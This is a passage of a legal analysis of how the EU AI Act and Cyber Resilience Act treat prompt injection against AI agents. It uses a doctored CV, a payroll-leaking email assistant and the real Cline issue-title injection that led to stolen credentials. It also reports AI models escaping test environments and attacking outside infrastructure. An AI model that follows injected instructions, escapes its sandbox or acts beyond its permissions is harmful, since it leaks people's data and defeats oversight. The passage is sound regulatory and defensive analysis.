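Article 26 also requires the chain to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who reads the five shortlisted applications may notice that the top candidate has never managed anything, but is much less likely to notice the woman in sixth place, because nobody opens her application. A better check would include a sample of the rejected CVs. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

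None of these duties requires the employer to look for new ways an attacker might hijack the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues find the light demands on deploying firms concerning, because those firms choose an agent's tools, permissions and working environment. In Lyon, the chain let the agent send rejections without approval. If the integrator's instructions allowed that, an authority would have little basis under Article 26 to object. The integrator's instructions therefore largely determine how much security the AI Act requires of the employer.

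### When the employer becomes the provider

The chain's position changes completely if Article 25(1) applies. A deploying firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

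The last of these could easily happen by accident. Suppose the chain had never bought a screening agent, and a manager in the personnel department told the company's general AI office assistant to rank the 200 applications. If the supplier had genuinely excluded recruitment, the chain would have changed the assistant's purpose. It would then be responsible for the risk management, testing and resilience described above, for software it did not build and may be unable to inspect.

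The European Union's July amendments give a new provider in this position some help. Under the revised Article 25(2), the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give targeted access for testing. A known susceptibility to injection would clearly be a failure mode. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the chain is likely to get the least help if it plainly ignored the supplier's terms. Article 25(4) separately requires written agreements with suppliers of components such as the model.

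### Incident reports and fines

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deploying firm becomes aware of the incident. A deploying firm that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the authority.

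The doctored CV may not count as a serious incident. Article 3(49) limits serious incidents to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last could apply here. EU law does not generally oblige a private employer to interview the best candidates, so a ranking that unfairly favours one applicant is probably not an infringement in itself. It would be different if the hidden text made the agent reject applicants of a particular ethnic origin, or if the agent leaked applicants' files because someone in the chain had neglected their GDPR duties. Ordinary manipulated rankings would go unreported, and authorities would learn little about how common they are.

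The amendments also changed who receives some reports. If the same company or group develops both the model and the agent, the provider now reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, which passes the information to the national authority. A model provider that sells its own recruitment agent would therefore report to the AI Office, while an integrator that builds on someone else's model would report to the national authority.

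A provider that breaches Article 9, 13 or 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a deploying firm's breaches of Article 26 and, since the July amendments, to breaches of the duties to cooperate under Article 25(2) and (4). Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

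For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. This reduced the maximum fine for neglecting Article 15 from €15 million to €3 million for an integrator with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million.

Article 99(4) lists the breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million. Failing to report a serious incident is not among them, so national rules determine the penalty for an independent integrator. But the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to the same amount for breaching any applicable provision, so two suppliers that conceal the same kind of incident could face quite different penalties.

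### Whether Article 15 suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15(5)'s list of vulnerabilities suits agents poorly because it focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points. An attacker can also exploit an agent over a long period, or combine actions that each look harmless to cause damage. They also object that the Act treats robustness mainly as a matter of backups and fail-safe plans. Two of the three authors work at The Future Society, a think tank that has also predicted that the technical standards now in preparation will probably not fully address the risks from agents.

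Nannini and colleagues think the same duty demands more, because it requires limits on the agent's privileges that are enforced outside the model. In their view, a written instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, so the tool interface should not offer the forbidden action. An agent's actions should never exceed the access rights of the person who requested them, and the system should reduce the agent's privileges when it reads untrusted material. The logs should distinguish actions the user started from those the agent started.

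The criticism of the list has little force when a doctored CV causes a single wrong output, because that is very close to what the list describes. It has more force if the hidden text sets off a chain of actions, such as searching old applications, copying addresses into a draft and emailing the draft outside the organisation. Each of those steps might be normal for a recruitment agent.

Limiting the agent's privileges would help against that longer attack. The integrator could prevent the agent from sending attachments, or require a recruiter's approval before rejections go out. But no permission setting can stop the agent from giving the wrong score, because giving scores is its job. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey finding that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm within their permitted powers. For a recruitment agent, resilience has to include both limits on its tools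 and checks on the documents it reads.

The papers disagree less about the scope of Article 15 than this contrast suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that its general wording is broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation, but object that it gives little guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues supply that guidance by reasoning from the duty's purpose. Their inference is persuasive for an agent with dangerous tools, since it is hard to see what else would make such a system resilient. But it is still an inference, because Article 15 does not mention privileges, and a provider could argue that some other measure was appropriate to its circumstances.

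A harmonised standard could settle much of this. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft European standard prEN 18282 will cover Article 15's cybersecurity duty. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft gives the example of an email agent that would be allowed to read messages but not to send or delete them. It also identifies open-ended code execution as a risk.

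In early 2026, prEN 18282 was still a working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies circulate a text for comment. The European standards organisations aimed to finish all the AI Act standards in the last quarter of 2026. Nannini and colleagues note that two major classifications of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafters to use. The international document ISO/IEC 27090 addresses prompt injection, but it offers guidance without testable requirements, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. Some providers will also be able to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act.

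### Agents outside the high-risk category

The AI Act classifies agents by their use, so two agents with the same design and weakness can have very different legal positions. The table applies Annex III to common types of agent, drawing on the classification by Nannini and colleagues.

| Agent | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Screens or ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Manages email and calendars | No |
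| Writes and tests code | No |
| Processes invoices and payments | No, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Answers customers' questions | No, unless it feeds into certain decisions about credit or insurance |
| Monitors and repairs computer systems | Only as a safety component of critical infrastructure |

Most office and coding agents are therefore outside Article 15. The Antwerp haulage company's email assistant could send the entire payroll to a stranger without anyone breaching the AI Act's cybersecurity rule for systems. Some other duties in the Act still apply, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, but these would not have protected the salary file.

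The boundary in the table is less stable than it looks, because a general office agent can do many of the jobs listed. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including in its instructions and sales materials. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying such systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials indicate that a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

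Suppose the office assistant's supplier forbids recruitment in its terms but advertises the product with a picture of it sorting CVs. Under the draft guidelines, the assistant would be high-risk from the start, and the supplier would be responsible for its resilience. If the supplier consistently excludes recruitment, the chain takes on that responsibility when its personnel department ignores the exclusion. A supplier that never mentions recruitment would also be treated as selling a high-risk system, which could bring many ordinary office agents under Article 15.

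Suppliers could challenge that default. Commission guidelines do not bind the courts, and a supplier could argue that it has not specified recruitment as a purpose if it never mentions it. The Commission's approach is still reasonable for a product sold as an assistant for any office task, since sorting job applications is an office task. It also gives suppliers a strong reason to state exclusions clearly and enforce them in the software. Nannini and colleagues give platform companies much the same choice between restricting the purpose by contract and technical means and designing for the strictest foreseeable use.

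### The postponement and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment on 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, the dates moved because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were all behind schedule.

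The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most duties of providers and deploying firms. A timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) shows that the Act's general application date did not change. Article 73 on serious incidents is outside the postponed sections, so it formally applies already. In practice it has little effect, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that identify them do not yet apply.

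Some recruitment agents will stay outside the rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can go on selling others of the same type and model. In November 2027, an integrator could launch a screening agent that doesn't check for hidden text, and it could still be selling that agent, unchanged, in 2029.

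Few integrators are likely to leave an agent unchanged for that long. Replacing the underlying language model would arguably be a significant change, because it can alter how the agent ranks people and how easily a stranger can manipulate it. If so, the integrator would lose the exemption the first time it replaced the model. Providers and deploying firms must bring high-risk systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

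## What the AI Act asks of the company that supplies the model

The integrator and the employer carry the high-risk duties, while the company that trained the language model has separate duties under Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. These duties apply whatever a customer's agent is for, so they cover the model behind the Antwerp email assistant as well as the one behind the Lyon screening agent. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

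Chapter V does not expressly require a model to resist injection. A provider probably does not breach it merely because its model follows hidden instructions while running in someone else's agent. An authority would have to find some other fault, such as failing to tell integrators about the weakness or, for the most capable models, testing too little.

### What integrators are entitled to know

Article 53(1)(b) requires the model provider to draw up documentation for integrators and keep it up to date. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the ways it can interact with outside software, the maximum size of its inputs and information about its training data. The list does not include injection or any kind of security test, so a provider could supply every item without mentioning that injected text can redirect the model.

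The documentation must also give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. A tendency to follow strangers' instructions is a serious limitation in a model used to build agents, so documentation that omits it seems inadequate. How much detail the provider must give is less clear. The integrator in Lyon must tell its customers what level of cybersecurity it has tested, so it needs figures or at least enough information to run its own tests. The integrator in Antwerp has few obligations under the Act, so it might only be able to demand a general warning.

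A provider may protect its trade secrets. That could justify withholding a collection of working attacks, but it would hardly justify withholding the rate at which attacks succeed, and Anthropic already publishes such rates. Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to give integrators necessary further information on request, normally within 14 days.

Some of the most useful information goes only to regulators. Providers of the most capable models must describe their adversarial testing in separate technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request but integrators cannot. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the knowledge gap between model providers and everyone further down the chain. They doubt that disclosure duties can solve the problem of responsibility spread across many parties, and Annex XII supports that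 doubt.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to give integrators this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. They must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use, but an integrator may have to measure the model's resistance to injection without the provider's help. An integrator that trains the model further to make it more resistant will rarely become a model provider itself, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally set the threshold for that at a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

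### The written agreement behind a high-risk agent

The integrator in Lyon has a second source of information because its agent is high-risk. Article 25(4) requires it to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component of the agent. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply fully with the Act, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". In July 2026, the European Union added "AI model" to the list of components, which made clear that model providers must also sign these agreements.

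A useful agreement on injection would cover test results against current attacks, notice before the provider replaces the model, and access for the integrator's own tests. Article 25(4) does not list these items, so the parties have to negotiate them. A small integrator has little bargaining power against a large model provider, but it can at least point out that both risk a fine without an agreement. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary template terms for these contracts.

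The article exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models. A volunteer who publishes a program for extracting text from PDFs owes the Lyon integrator nothing under Article 25(4), even if that program passes on the white letters. A company that publishes an open general-purpose model must still have a written agreement with the integrator. This is awkward in practice because anyone can download such a model without the publisher knowing. The publisher might argue that its licence is the written agreement, but a standard licence that disclaims all responsibility would not provide for the help the article requires.

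Like the other duties for high-risk systems, Article 25(4) does not apply yet, and it will not normally help the integrator in Antwerp.

### Testing the most capable models

Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models have additional duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. According to Recital 114, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, these duties apply whether the provider supplies the model on its own or embedded in a system. The provider therefore remains responsible after an integrator builds the model into an agent.

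Adversarial testing means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. Article 55 requires it "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", so whether the provider must test for injection depends on whether injection creates a systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain".

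The leak of one haulage company's payroll is far below that level. An attack that works on every agent built on a popular model comes much closer, because one weakness in the model then becomes a weakness in thousands of products. The consequences of a hijacking also depend on the model's capabilities. A stranger who hijacks a weak agent can steal a file, but one who hijacks a very capable agent may be able to use it to break into other companies. Those more serious consequences are *specific* to advanced models, even though a provider could object that injection itself is not, since weaker models also follow injected text and often do so more readily. Recital 110 also lists the effects of tool use, including interference with critical infrastructure, among the risks to consider.

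A provider would therefore struggle to defend never having tested whether injected text could turn its most capable model into a hacking tool. But it could probably leave the integrator to deal with ordinary leaks of office files without breaching Article 55.

### Whether "cybersecurity protection" includes injection

Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate "cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. On the plainest reading, the provider must stop outsiders from stealing the model or tampering with it. Injection doesn't involve stealing or altering the model. After the Antwerp assistant followed the instructions in the shelving brochure, the model was unchanged and still on its provider's servers.

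Recital 115 complicates this reading because it lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things the protection should consider, alongside leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and theft. A user who persuades a model to help with a weapon after it has refused circumvents a safety measure. A stranger whose hidden text overcomes the model's training to ignore instructions in tool output arguably does too. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also supports a wide reading, because its definition of cybersecurity includes protecting a system's users and other people affected by cyber threats.

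For ordinary hijackings, the narrow reading is still better. The recital concerns systemic risks from malicious use or attacks, and the measures it suggests, such as securing weights, servers and data sets, would not prevent injection through an email. Lawmakers expressly included manipulated inputs in the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5) but not in Article 55, and a recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks. Article 55's cybersecurity duty probably covers injection only where it could lead to a systemic risk, and even then the separate duty to mitigate systemic risks is the more natural basis for a case.

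### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how model providers can comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

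Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but unlike a harmonised standard, it gives them no presumption of conformity, according to the recitals of the July amendments.

The chapter treats theft and misbehaviour separately. Its security commitment covers unauthorised access to the model, unauthorised release and theft. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download. This exemption makes sense only if the aim is to keep the weights secret, because an exempt model could be just as easy to hijack as one that is covered.

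Under the Code's safety commitment, which covers manipulation through inputs, signatories must adopt safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as filtering inputs and outputs. For agents, the Code suggests specialised communication protocols, tools for monitoring incidents and ways to identify models. Signatories must also test a model with the kind of tool access it will have in use.

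These requirements are meant to control systemic risks. The Code requires signatories to examine four such risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and "harmful manipulation", which means manipulating people rather than models. Injection is not one of the four, although it could be a route to cyber offence. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Code much more demanding than the Act on misuse and cybersecurity, but warn that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the limits on agents.

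The Code also commits providers to defining who inside the company is responsible for systemic risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission study published in October 2026, interprets this commitment and supplies a checklist. Providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power.

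If a new model turned out to be dangerously easy to hijack, the allocation of responsibility should show who accepted that risk before release and who was supposed to check the decision. This would help the AI Office investigate, but it would not give the integrator or the haulage company's drivers a claim, because the Code concerns responsibility within the provider.

### When a hijacking becomes a serious incident

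Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but the Code does. The deadlines below run from the moment a signatory learns that its model was involved. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | First report due within | A hijacked agent that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
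| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Destroys the pump controls at a water company |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Gives an attacker control of a cloud company's servers |
| Death | 10 days | Deletes a patient's allergy warning, with fatal results |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Publishes the medical files of 100,000 people |

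The row on cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act, because Article 3(49) does not list breaking into a computer system as a harm. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague.

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The wording of Article 3(49) makes that warning plausible. A break-in by an agent may meet the definition of a serious incident if it damages property or exposes personal data in breach of data protection law, but may not if it does neither.

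Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this report. One possible ground for doubt is that the Act does not apply to the testing of models before they reach the market. But under Recital 115, a provider should report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion fits that wording better, though the testing exemption leaves the question open to dispute.

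The Hugging Face incident is useful here only for judging how serious an incident must be, because it did not involve injection. The testing exemption would also be irrelevant in Antwerp, since the model was already on the market and a customer was using it.

The payroll leak, like a leak of job applications, could be a serious incident only if someone had infringed the GDPR. But A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes the Commission's view that only significant, large-scale interference with fundamental rights is reportable. That draft concerns high-risk systems, but the definition of a serious incident for those systems also comes from Article 3(49). A leak of one company's payroll would almost certainly fall short of that threshold. It is more likely to qualify under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, though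 a single stolen file is still a weak case.

The hijacking of a single agent at a water company could be a reportable incident if it did irreversible damage. The provider might also have a reportable incident if the same email made agents at a thousand companies leak their payroll files, even if no single leak qualified on its own.

The provider would first have to learn of the hijacking, and it may process the hidden sentence and the resulting tool call without knowing that the clerk never wanted the file sent. The Act does not require the integrator of an ordinary office agent to tell the model provider about a hijacking. Signatories to the Code promise to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and to give customers a way to report them, but a haulage company may never discover which model its assistant runs on.

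A provider that knows about an incident must still judge for itself whether it is serious enough to report. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, complain that companies now decide how, when and what to report. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the EU's rules also do not require an independent outside investigation. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the account of the Commission's template in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

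### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Model providers had duties under Chapter V for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model, and require it to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

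Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently breaches Article 53 or 55, gives misleading answers to a request for information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 does not include the rule that caps smaller companies' fines at the lower of the two figures.

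An integrator that believes a model provider has hidden a weakness can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The complaint must give reasons and describe the facts, so the integrator's injection tests would be valuable evidence. The article does not give this right to the deploying firm or to the people whose data leaked.

The AI Office has wider powers over a company that builds an agent on its own model. The July amendments make it the sole supervisor of most such agents and allow it to inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. However, there are few duties for it to enforce when the agent is an ordinary email assistant.

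The AI Office first used its new powers over model providers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

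*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. On 6 December, the Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, so a first decision would probably concern how far the Act governs work inside a laboratory. It might do little to clarify a provider's duties when a stranger hijacks a customer's agent.

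## The Cyber Resilience Act applied to a hijacked coding agent

The AI Act's cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems does not apply to most coding agents, because writing software is not a high-risk use. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to software that a company supplies to users in the EU, regardless of what an agent is for. It places most of its duties on the manufacturer, which for an agent is usually the integrator. A February 2026 incident involving Cline is a useful test of those duties. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their code editor or run from a command line.

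### The Cline incident

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, they added an AI agent to read and respond to new issues. The fullest account of what followed is *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and Cline had allowed it to run commands and edit files. Khan found that the agent would follow instructions a stranger put in the title of an issue. This worked every time he tried it on a copy of the project. An attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish new versions of its product.

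Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, but nobody dealt with it. On 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the agent the same day and began replacing its credentials. The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working Cline credentials, and he passed this on to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked them all, but it had deleted the wrong token (a kind of password that one program presents to another) and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

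Version 2.3.0 also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on users' computers without their asking for it. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline replaced the release, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline maintains that the release contained no malicious code and that its editor extensions were never affected, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the release as malicious. The known harm to users was modest, but whoever held the token could have used it to send them much more harmful software.

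Khan thought the issue-reading agent was the thief's most obvious way in, but he could not be certain. The aggregator Plushcap, summarizing Cline's own post-mortem, traces the incident to the injection flaw Khan had reported.

Cline was both the deploying firm for the hijacked agent, which it ran for its own staff, and the integrator of the coding agent that its users installed. The CRA regulates only what a manufacturer supplies to others, so Cline's obligations under it depend on which agent is at issue.

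### Which agents count as products

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network, together with certain remote processing that it needs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 treats software as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems, but not if it runs remotely and users only access it. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Jones Day expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to follow the Commission's reading (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

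| Type of agent | Does the CRA cover it? |
|---|---|
| Desktop program or command-line tool | Yes |
| Browser extension | Yes, because the user installs it locally |
| Agent that people use only through a website | No, unless it supports the functionality of a covered product |
| Free open-source agent | Only if its publisher supplies it commercially |

The haulage company's email assistant in Antwerp would be a product under the CRA if the integrator supplied it as a desktop program, but not if the payroll clerk opened it in a browser tab. This distinction is awkward for a law about security, because the hidden sentence in the shelving brochure would work equally well in either case. It exists partly because EU law leaves many remote services to NIS2. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) relied on this when it asked the Commission to keep general-purpose cloud services out of the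 CRA.

The gap is narrower in practice than it appears in the table, because many suppliers offer the same agent both as a website and as a desktop program. The supplier's servers may then count as part of the desktop program, and securing them for desktop users will usually protect website users too.

Whether the publisher of an open-source agent counts as a manufacturer under the Act depends partly on how it makes money from the agent. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's approach, publishing free open-source software does not in itself put it on the market, and neither does offering optional paid support. Charging for the software, or using it to make money from other products or services, does put it on the market. A hobbyist who gives away a coding agent is therefore outside the Act, but a company that gives one away to sell access to the models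 behind it is probably a manufacturer. Cline's status would depend on facts of this kind.

A company that publishes a free version alongside a paid one may instead be an "open-source software steward" for the free version. Stewards have lighter duties and are exempt from the Act's fines. They must still report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, as ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.

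### Whether the model is part of the product

The installed part of a coding agent is usually only the program that calls the tools. The model runs on a server, often another company's. Whether the model is part of the product depends on the Act's definition of "remote data processing", which has three conditions. According to the security consultancy Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), the processing must happen at a distance, the product must need it to perform one of its functions, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed the software or taken responsibility for its development.

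Nearly every hosted model meets the distance and necessity conditions, so the outcome depends on who developed the model. According to Sorena AI, a compliance vendor, the Commission's March draft required the software to be tailor-made for the manufacturer to its own specifications. A general-purpose service that anyone can buy would normally fail that test. The final guidance seems to take the same line, since Schutzwerk treats another company's generic storage service as an outside dependency.

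| How the agent gets its model | Likely status of the model |
|---|---|
| The agent's maker developed the model and hosts it | Remote data processing, so part of the product |
| Another company built the model solely for this agent, to its maker's specifications | Remote data processing, so part of the product |
| The maker ships a downloaded model inside the agent | Component |
| The agent calls another company's general-purpose model over an interface | Outside service, which the maker must assess much like a component |

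DLA Piper (2026) similarly concludes that, for ordinary software, an installed component and the vendor's servers may be one product if the component works only with those servers. A model provider that sells its own desktop agent therefore has to meet the CRA's requirements for both the model and the program. An independent integrator that builds an agent on the same model doesn't have to meet them for the model. The company that supplies the model to the integrator over an interface has not supplied a product, so nobody owes the CRA's full duties for the model itself.

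Article 13(5) partly fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that those components do not compromise the product. According to Schutzwerk, manufacturers must also assess any outside service their product depends on as they would a component, with due diligence proportionate to the risk. For a language model, this would plausibly mean examining the provider's injection tests, running injection tests on the finished agent, and finding out how much notice the provider gives before changing the model.

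Every available model sometimes follows injected text, so due diligence cannot require an integrator to refuse any model that does. The integrator has to limit the damage with safeguards around the model. It must design these with whatever information it can get, because Article 13(5) gives it no right to demand test results from the provider. The AI Act's documentation duties help a little in getting that information, though a good contract would help more.

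### Whether susceptibility to injection is a vulnerability

Several of the CRA's duties apply only to a "vulnerability". The Act defines this term in much the same words as NIS2, so a tendency to follow strangers' instructions counts as a susceptibility here too. One of the Act's recitals also gives adversarial attacks as an example of AI-specific vulnerabilities. The tendency counts even though all language models share it, because the definition does not depend on whether a product is worse than its competitors.

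Counting an agent's vulnerabilities is harder. An authority could treat an agent's general susceptibility to injection as a single vulnerability, or it could count each route by which injected text can do damage. At Cline, the route led from an issue title, through the agent's permission to run commands, to the publishing credentials.

Treating each injection route as a separate vulnerability fits the rest of the Act better than treating an agent's general susceptibility to injection as a single one. Under the guidance, a manufacturer need not report a vulnerability if it knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. If general susceptibility were a single vulnerability, a company that knew in 2025 that an attacker had hijacked its agent would never have to report an injection into that agent.

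The Act's concept of an "exploitable" vulnerability supports the same conclusion. The law firm CMS describes it as a vulnerability that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. These conditions include the agent's permissions. A model that follows hidden instructions may be harmless in an agent that can only read public manuals but dangerous in one that can open a folder of passwords. Software companies already assign vulnerability numbers to particular injection flaws, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak in its Copilot assistant, rather than to prompt injection as a whole.

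A separate flaw in Cline's tools is an easier case because it was clearly a vulnerability in the product. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* describes a component of the command-line tool that accepted connections from any website the developer visited. A hostile site could use the connection to insert prompts into a running agent. The weakness was in software on users' machines, and an engineer could fix it by adding a check.

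### Selling an agent with a weakness that nobody can remove

From 11 December 2027, Annex I requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could ban every agent that handles text from outsiders, because injection is well known in the industry and attacks still succeed in tests of well-defended coding agents.

The ban has some flexibility. Under Annex I, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, it applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". The annex's general requirement is an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which an imperfect product can meet. The Commission also accepts in its guidance that manufacturers cannot eliminate risk entirely.

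Orrick reports that, under the guidance, a manufacturer may sell a product only if it has addressed the remaining risks well enough to meet the Act's requirements. If the available measures cannot do that, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Cost, commercial strategy and appetite for risk do not on their own justify leaving a risk in place. This makes the CRA stricter on paper than the GDPR and NIS2, which both let a company take cost into account.

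Suppose an integrator tests its coding agent and finds that hidden text in a downloaded package can make the agent send out passwords stored in the developer's project. The integrator could add a filter, but some attacks would get past it. It could also warn users to open only projects they trust. Schutzwerk considers a closely similar case, a notice telling customers to use a device "in trusted networks only", and concludes that the notice does not replace proper access control. A warning about untrusted projects would be even less adequate, because developers routinely download code written by strangers.

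A better answer is to limit what the hijacked agent can reach. The integrator could run it in an isolated environment without the passwords, block outgoing connections by default, or require approval for each new address. Other parts of Annex I support this approach by requiring products to have a secure default configuration, protect commands and data against changes the user has not authorised, limit the ways attackers can get in, and reduce the impact of incidents. A mode in which the agent approves all its own actions would be hard to defend as the default, even if experienced users like it.

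A change of function can be small. Khan recommended that Cline remove its issue-reading agent's ability to run commands and edit files, leaving it able to read files and use a few necessary GitHub functions. The agent could still have done its job of sorting bug reports. A change of purpose is more drastic. For example, an integrator might sell an agent only for use on a company's own code, in an environment cut off from the internet. The guidance allows a manufacturer to rely on a protected environment like this, as long as it is real and documented.

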